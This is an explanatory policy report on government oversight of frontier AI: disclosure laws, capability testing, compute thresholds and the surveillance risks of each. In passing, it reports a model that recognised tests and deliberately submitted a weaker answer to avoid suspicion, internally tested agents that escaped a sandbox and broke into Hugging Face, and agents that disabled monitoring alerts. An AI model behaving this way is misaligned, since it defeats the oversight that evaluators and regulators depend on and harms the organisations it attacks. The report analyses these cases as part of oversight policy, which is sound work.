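# How governments could enforce transparency about frontier AI capabilities, and the surveillance risks

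## What governments want to know about frontier AI and how they could find out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each company knows what its newest model can do long before outsiders do. Since about 2023, governments have been trying to learn more, and sooner. Legislators have written reporting requirements, government institutes test models, outside auditors examine company records, and researchers have proposed tracking the computing power used for training. Some of these measures affect only a few firms, but others would rely on cloud providers, chip owners or records of chatbot conversations, and critics worry that these could grow into surveillance of ordinary people.

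*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential case for government involvement. It argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and that models spread quickly. A regulator would therefore have to act before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous, so the paper defined frontier models by what they could turn out to do. It admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a statute, and it asked for ways to give regulators "visibility" into development.

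### Six weeks inside Anthropic

A capability is what a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, as distinct from what it usually does. In early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, with capabilities that mattered to governments. With little human steering, it could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's technical document, dates the start of widespread internal use to February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, so staff had been using it for 42 days while the public had only press reports about it.

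It is only partly clear what the US government knew during those weeks. Government organizations were among the outside testers. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before it gave the model to a limited set of partners. On launch day, an official would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been feuding for months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that nine days later some agencies were still discussing the terms on which they might use the model. Meanwhile, an unauthorized group on the chat service Discord had gained access on the day of the announcement and kept it for weeks. The group had the model before CISA, the federal agency for cyber defense,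 according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). Which officials learned what, and when, seems to have depended largely on Anthropic's choices and the state of its feud with the Pentagon.

Governments want to know about new capabilities early because defenders need time, and governments have networks of their own to defend. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. A more serious case followed in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had gone to the US government first and consulted it on what to make public and when.

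Both episodes happened during internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Unlike a model still in development, an internally deployed system is already in use. It may also be riskier than the public version of the same model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and they may let a model read proprietary code, change experimental code or start training runs. Internally deployed systems also help build the next model, so they affect what the public eventually gets.

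Outsiders can learn about a released product from users who complain about it, researchers who probe it and competitors who take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system generates no such signals, so a regulator would need information just to know what information to demand. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols the Food and Drug Administration sees before and during testing.

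The gap may soon widen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. If the companies did so, rules that take effect at release would never apply to the strongest systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

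### Capabilities, compute and use

A government can look at a model's capabilities, the compute behind it, or what people do with it, and different parties hold information about each. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit browser flaws is a capability, known to its developer and testers. The length and size of its training run are facts about compute, which the owner of the chips can also see. The prompts that partner organizations entered are an example of use. Anthropic ran automated classifiers over the partners' traffic to look for work such as building computer worms or developing exploits, but it did not block what the classifiers flagged.

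Governments cannot tell from the size of a training run whether the resulting model can attack a power company, and they would learn more from conversation logs about the people in them than about the limits of the model. Policy proposals still often substitute one kind of fact for another, whether about training, capabilities or use, usually because the fact a government wants is hard to measure and another is easy.

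### Why a test can miss what a model can do

Capabilities are the hardest of these things to find out, because test results depend heavily on how much work testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular in which the main change was to let models work for longer. Testers normally cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model may process in an attempt. AISI raised its cap to 50 million. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

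AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. A government that received only the first figure could not guess the second. The extra tokens cost only about $10 per attempt on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and many repeats. The finding concerns cyber tasks, and AISI notes that results from METR, an independent evaluator, suggest it may not apply to all software engineering.

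AISI then tested Mythos Preview. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the score probably understates its ability. But the score may also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

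To measure a model's full abilities, testers also need a version without its safeguards. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. If AISI had tested the public versions, it would have measured the models' abilities and safeguards together. When a company hasn't released a model's weights, testers generally need its help to disable the safeguards, so a thorough government test depends on the company's cooperation or a power to compel it.

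A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for this in Mythos Preview by translating the model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. In automated audits, they found signs in 7.6% of the model's turns that it took the situation for an evaluation, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. The model's text usually gave no hint of this. When the researchers suppressed the relevant internal patterns in an early version, misbehavior rose moderately, especially cooperation with misuse. So the model behaved somewhat better in audits than it would have if it had not recognized them.

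That result is about conduct. The equivalent for capabilities is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, and the evidence for it is thinner. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher read the twenty it flagged. One counted as possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a prediction task but submitted a less accurate entry because, according to its written reasoning, a near-perfect score would look suspicious. Anthropic read this as an attempt to avoid being caught cheating, which seems right and is different from hiding an ability. The score still depended on how a reader might react to it.

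For these reasons, a success in a test is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes an attack has the ability to do so, whatever else went wrong in the test, but a failure may be due to a small budget, a clumsy setup, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic knew Mythos Preview better than any regulator could, yet it acknowledged discovering oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. If a law required companies to report results but not test conditions, a company could comply by truthfully reporting a low score that could understate what its model can do.

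### What compute can and cannot stand in for

Compute is easier to count. The standard estimate for training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. For each token it reads, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

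6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The compute used to train this model is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in California's law. To cross California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

An outsider can reach the same figure from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% of that peak. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and need nine million seconds, or about 104 days, for the job. Compute appeals to regulators mainly because anyone who knows the size of the cluster and how long it was busy can make this estimate without seeing the code or training data.

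Training compute is a rough guide to capability. The formula has to count only the active parameters in designs that use part of the model for each token, and it omits some of the later training that now contributes much to capability. Better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, and the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. Training compute also doesn't capture differences that arise when someone runs the finished model. In AISI's experiment, the illustrative model has the same training FLOP whether it succeeds 5% or 30% of the time. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a compute threshold only as an initial way to identify candidates, and it works well for that, but someone still has to examine the models it identifies.

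### Getting the information, and making refusal costly

| Way of finding out | What a government can learn | Who supplies it | Whose private data may be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Test results, safeguards and incidents, in the company's own account | The developer | Users', if reports go into how people use the model |
| Government tests | Capabilities, under conditions the testers choose | The developer, by giving access | Hardly anyone's, beyond company secrets |
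| Audits | Whether the company's claims fit its internal evidence | The developer, to the auditor | Employees', and users' if logs are part of the evidence |
| Whistleblowers | What the company left out | Employees | The whistleblower's own |
| Monitoring of compute | Where, when and on what scale someone trains a model | Cloud providers and chip owners | That of customers who rent computing power |

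Reports are the cheapest of these methods and the easiest for developers to slant. They also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow almost sixfold between annual reports, and Mythos Preview later performed well above the trend. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues propose that a developer write a report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why the deployment is safe. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant a report in late February.

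Whistleblowers and auditors matter because they can catch false or incomplete reports. Compute monitoring meets a more basic need because it could alert a government to a developer that has never reported at all.

None of this works for long unless governments can penalize companies that refuse. A government can fine a company that does not report, but the fine has to be large relative to what a few months of secrecy is worth. It can make the company or its executives liable for false statements, but this deters lying more than silence, so companies must already have a duty to disclose. It can also withdraw its own contracts, but this hurts only companies that want them and may cut agencies off from the model they hope to examine. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in an unrelated dispute shortly before other parts of the government sought access to Mythos Preview.

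Blocking a release may be the heaviest penalty for a commercial product, but it does not prevent internal deployment, and Anthropic had itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. Kwon and Casper identified this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. Its enforcement provisions applied only to systems released outside the company. Anderljung and colleagues had contemplated requiring a license for development as well as deployment, which would close the gap but give government much more control over research.

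### Telling the government and telling the public

Some information is useful to a government but dangerous to publish. A description of how to break a widely used cipher helps the agency that must replace it, but it helps a thief just as much, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that details of training runs and planned applications go only to government, while risk assessments, incidents and evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to other developers and independent experts. They conceded that the categories overlap. A new technique for controlling a model is a safety measure that others should copy, but it can also be a trade secret.

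One drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether officials understood the information they received or acted on it. In the cryptography case, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that partial disclosure led to a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The rules themselves can also be kept secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August 2026 but did not publish. Kolt and colleagues asked that any agency receiving such reports be able to protect, understand and act on them, and be independent enough to do so impartially.

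### When oversight of a company becomes surveillance of people

Metadata records who carried out an activity, when and how much, while content is the data, code or conversation involved. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 104 days to train a model, the rental details are metadata and the training text is content. For a chatbot, metadata includes the account and the time and length of a session, and the user's questions are content. The distinction is useful, but limiting collection to metadata doesn't guarantee privacy. A record that a company trained a large model reveals nothing intimate about anyone, but one could infer a good deal about a named person from a record that they opened a mental-health chatbot at three in the morning on eleven nights.

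Suppose a government requires cloud providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. The reports would name a handful of companies, most of them already known. Officials then worry that developers will split their runs among several accounts, so they lower the threshold, and university laboratories and small firms enter the records. Next, officials find that they cannot tell a language model from a weather simulation by its size, so they ask providers to look at what customers are running, which moves the system from metadata to content. Finally, another agency learns that the records exist and wants them for tax or immigration cases. Each step addresses a real problem with the one before. By the end, the government holds information about identifiable people whom nobody suspects of anything, and can use it against them for reasons unrelated to AI. This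 is surveillance in the ordinary sense, and the last step is an example of function creep, in which a monitoring system spreads beyond its original purposes or targets.

Testing a model directly avoids most of this, since it requires only the model and some computers, and no customer data. However, interpreting the results can require records of ordinary use. To judge how far Mythos Preview's signs of test awareness were specific to tests, Anthropic looked for the same signs in 465 transcripts of coding sessions from its internal deployment, and found them in only about 0.3% of the model's turns. An auditor repeating the comparison for a public model would have to ask for customers' conversations.

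## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California and the European Union both require frontier developers to report on their own models. California relies mainly on making large developers publish how they manage the most serious risks, and the state can sue a developer that doesn't do what it said. The European Union relies more on a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents, examine a model for itself and fine a company a share of its worldwide revenue.

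### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward that total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

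The law covers catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

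SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what they do about them, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they handle risks from internal use. If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law prescribes no tests and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Each company picks its own thresholds, but it must comply with what it has published.

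A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card like the one for Mythos Preview meets the requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

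Information about internal deployment goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's disaster-response agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summary, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. Legislators made these assessments confidential in late amendments, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September.

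Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and death or injury results.
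- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A company may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers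 must also run an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on it every quarter. The new protection doesn't cover disclosures to the press, and legislators dropped contractors from it late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) focuses on this narrowing.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident as required, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. False statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

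New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, is similar to California's law but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It has no whistleblower provisions, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The act takes effect in January 2027, with an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, whereas California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, lists all three laws as enacted.

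### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure, unless the provider persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong there. The Act sets no revenue threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

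The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate compute long before a large run, so they usually know in advance. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. European law also covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws, including, according to CSIS, large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental damage.

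The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office a framework for managing risk and, normally by the time of release, a report on each model with its evaluations and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Unlike California's transparency reports, these go to the regulator first, and companies have to publish at most a summary. Initial incident reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

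The AI Office couldn't enforce these rules until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its enforcement powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office can demand documentation from companies. If the documents leave doubt about compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk, it can evaluate a model or commission an independent evaluation, with access to source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

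The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to companies that break the rules, refuse access or give misleading answers. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. A company could rationally decide to pay the Californian penalty to keep a secret, though penalties for several violations would add up and a public lawsuit would also do damage.

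The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, chiefly to delay rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, and Christoph still gave that date in May 2026.

### One model under both laws

Suppose a large developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens and plans to sell it in both California and the European Union. By the estimate in the previous section, the training run takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day if spread evenly over 120 days. The developer then uses the model internally for 42 days before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

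| Day | Event | What California receives | What the European Union receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training begins | Nothing | A notice, within two weeks of the developer's learning that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | Nothing more, if the developer has already given notice |
| 67 | The run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing, although the model now meets the state's definition | Nothing more |
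| 120 | Internal use begins | A confidential summary of any risk assessment, in the next quarterly filing, possibly as late as day 210 | Nothing automatically |
| 162 | Release | A public transparency report | A model report for the AI Office, if the developer signed the Code, and a public summary of the training data |

The European notice comes early but mostly covers the size of the training run, while California's quarterly summary covers the risks but can come much later. If Anthropic had filed at the end of each calendar quarter, the state would have received a summary on March 31, which would have been 35 days after Mythos Preview went into widespread internal use and a week before the announcement. If it had filed in mid-February, the next summary would have been due in mid-May. The law calls for written updates "as appropriate" between filings but doesn't specify that a large jump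 in capability warrants one.

Under both laws, regulators examine companies and their models, and neither law routinely requires companies to hand over records about their users. An incident report could still describe a victim or a customer, and an AI Office inquiry could reach personal data in company documents. The private individuals most exposed are employees who report their employers, and California exempts their reports from public records requests.

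### The gap before release

In both places, the fullest disclosure is due at release, so a developer can postpone it by keeping a model inside the company. The table assumes a planned European release because the AI Act puts its duties on a "provider", a company that places a model on the European market. Its preamble says the duties shouldn't apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A developer that trained a model in California for its own research could argue that it owed the AI Office nothing, not even the first notice. A company whose internal model writes much of the code for its public products would have a weaker argument, since the model might be essential to what it sells.

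SB 53 is unusual because it covers internal deployment. However, the developer decides what to assess and, within reason, when to file, and Cal OES receives only a summary. If the companies that Mills described permanently kept their strongest models in-house, California would still receive these summaries, but the public would never get a transparency report on those models.

Another part of the gap appeared in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state says about 700 AI agents (copies of models working with little human direction) attacked for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Yet the state also said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold,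 as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Under California's definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The break-in exposed five customer datasets, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The best argument for a duty to report would have relied on the provision about models that deceive their developers, but the state would have had to find both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, on July 21.

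A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the breach of Hugging Face. It would not cover the damage to OpenAI's own research infrastructure in the same episode, because it applies only to other organizations, although a regulator should surely hear about a model that can break into its developer's systems.

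### What California's law has produced

The laws' most visible result so far is a set of published frameworks and system cards, most of which the leading companies were already writing. Outsiders can now treat these documents as legal commitments. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The accusation is unproven, and before SB 53 it would have been only a complaint about a broken promise.

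The public can see much less of what the companies have told the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and summaries on internal use, but it gives no count of either. The first annual report on incidents is not due until January 2027, and it will contain only anonymized totals. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes close to the statute's fourth kind of critical incident. Any report OpenAI filed is confidential, so the public can't tell whether the company complied or concluded that it had nothing to report.

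No fine under SB 53 has been reported. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack, he brought the claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, according to Xinhua. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53. But the older laws let Bonta seek restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty.

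The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on September 30. If the figures are right, an ordinary investigation uncovered dozens of undisclosed incidents. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them, because loss of control normally has to cause death or injury to be reportable. The counts give little indication of how serious the incidents were. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

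### The European Union's wait for Mythos

Europe's first prominent dispute over government access to a frontier model began before the AI Office had its powers. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, European officials wanted to examine it, while OpenAI gave the Commission access to its own new model. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August.

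In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that within days Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's early-access program for selected organizations. On June 12, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked access to Mythos for anyone who wasn't a US citizen, according to CSIS. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on July 1 that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to effective access.

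ENISA gained access in September. By then the model was Mythos 5, which selected partners had been using for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) described negotiations between Brussels and the company. The threat of a formal demand may have helped, but the reports don't establish that the Commission made one. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its access didn't test the office's power to evaluate a model.

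A formal demand might not have worked. The think tank CEPS (2026) argued that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules already apply to developers outside the EU that place a model on the European market. Anthropic could have replied that a model it had withheld from general release wasn't on that market, at least until European organizations began to use it. Even a valid demand could have left the company facing a European fine if it refused and American penalties if it complied. The threat of a fine doesn't help much when a developer's own government has forbidden it to hand over the model.

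### Criticisms of the laws, and the replies

Critics of SB 53 say that it can turn into box-ticking, because companies write their own rules and mostly report on themselves. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 draft would have started the audits in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow.

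The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a guide to implementing the law, *Trust but Verify*, in November 2026. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law produces evidence for better rules later. In the meantime, it leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify what the companies say.

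That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but California still has weak means of verifying what companies disclose. Cal OES must review incident reports, yet SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect the evidence behind a summary. The Carnegie analysis itself concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that automates AI research. Companies also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because they must obey them. The analysis lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state has to make early, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Outside scrutiny can expose some weak disclosures, as when the evaluator METR criticized one of Anthropic's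 published risk reports, but it still depends heavily on what a company agrees to show.

Redaction is also a concern. CalMatters (2025) noted that passages companies call trade secrets may be removed even from the incident reports that state officials pass on to legislators and the governor. The argument for redaction is that some details would help attackers or competitors. Companies must also keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish, which the attorney general could compare with the public versions in a later lawsuit. This would deter companies from redacting too much only if the attorney general had a reason to investigate.

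State capacity may be the more serious problem, because Cal OES has to judge confidential summaries without the help of public criticism. It competes with the companies for a small pool of specialists. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group OpenAI. The AI Office has stronger powers, but to use them it also needs people who can tell a careful evaluation from one that missed what a model can do.

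The cost of complying with SB 53 looks modest, although companies object to the cost of disclosure laws, especially if every state writes its own version. The heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and an existing system card can serve as the transparency report. CSIS observes that the state proposals that became law were the ones that resembled existing industry practice. This answers much of the complaint about cost, but it also suggests that the laws have changed less than their supporters hoped. The European rules are more demanding and can reach smaller firms, because they have a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. The concern about conflicting state rules is more credible, since a single incident may soon fall under a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem by allowing Cal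 OES to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, but members of Congress have also proposed bills that would override the state laws.

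## Federal reporting orders and pre-release testing in the United States

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report on their models or submit them for testing. Presidents have instead used executive orders, voluntary agreements and powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their models. Donald Trump revoked that requirement on his first day back in office, then in June 2026 invited developers to let the government test their strongest models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department required an export license for two of Anthropic's models, and critics began to argue that the voluntary arrangement was in effect a licensing system.

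### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The requirement covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

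Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would meet that computing threshold. Running at 40% of peak, it would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 such chips fell below the owners' threshold but could still train a reportable model in about 290 days. Officials could also compare the two kinds of report, and if somebody reported a huge cluster but nobody reported a model, they could ask what the cluster was used for.

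In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies. The reports would have covered the companies' own models and machines, while a separate proposal dealt with the customers of cloud providers.

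This would have given the government earlier notice than California's law does, and a company that kept a model for internal use would have had to file the same reports as one that sold it. But the order did not require companies to run any particular test, so a developer that tested lightly would have had little to report.

It was also uncertain whether the Defense Production Act allowed such a rule. The Act lets the government demand information it needs to administer the Act, and the Commerce Department had long used this power to survey defense suppliers. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Supporters saw the rule as another such survey, since the military has an interest in knowing who can build advanced AI and whether a rival could steal it. Critics replied that a permanent duty to report safety tests was regulation, and that Congress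 had not authorized it in a law about securing production. Their case grew stronger in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

No court decided the question. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and BIS never issued a final rule.

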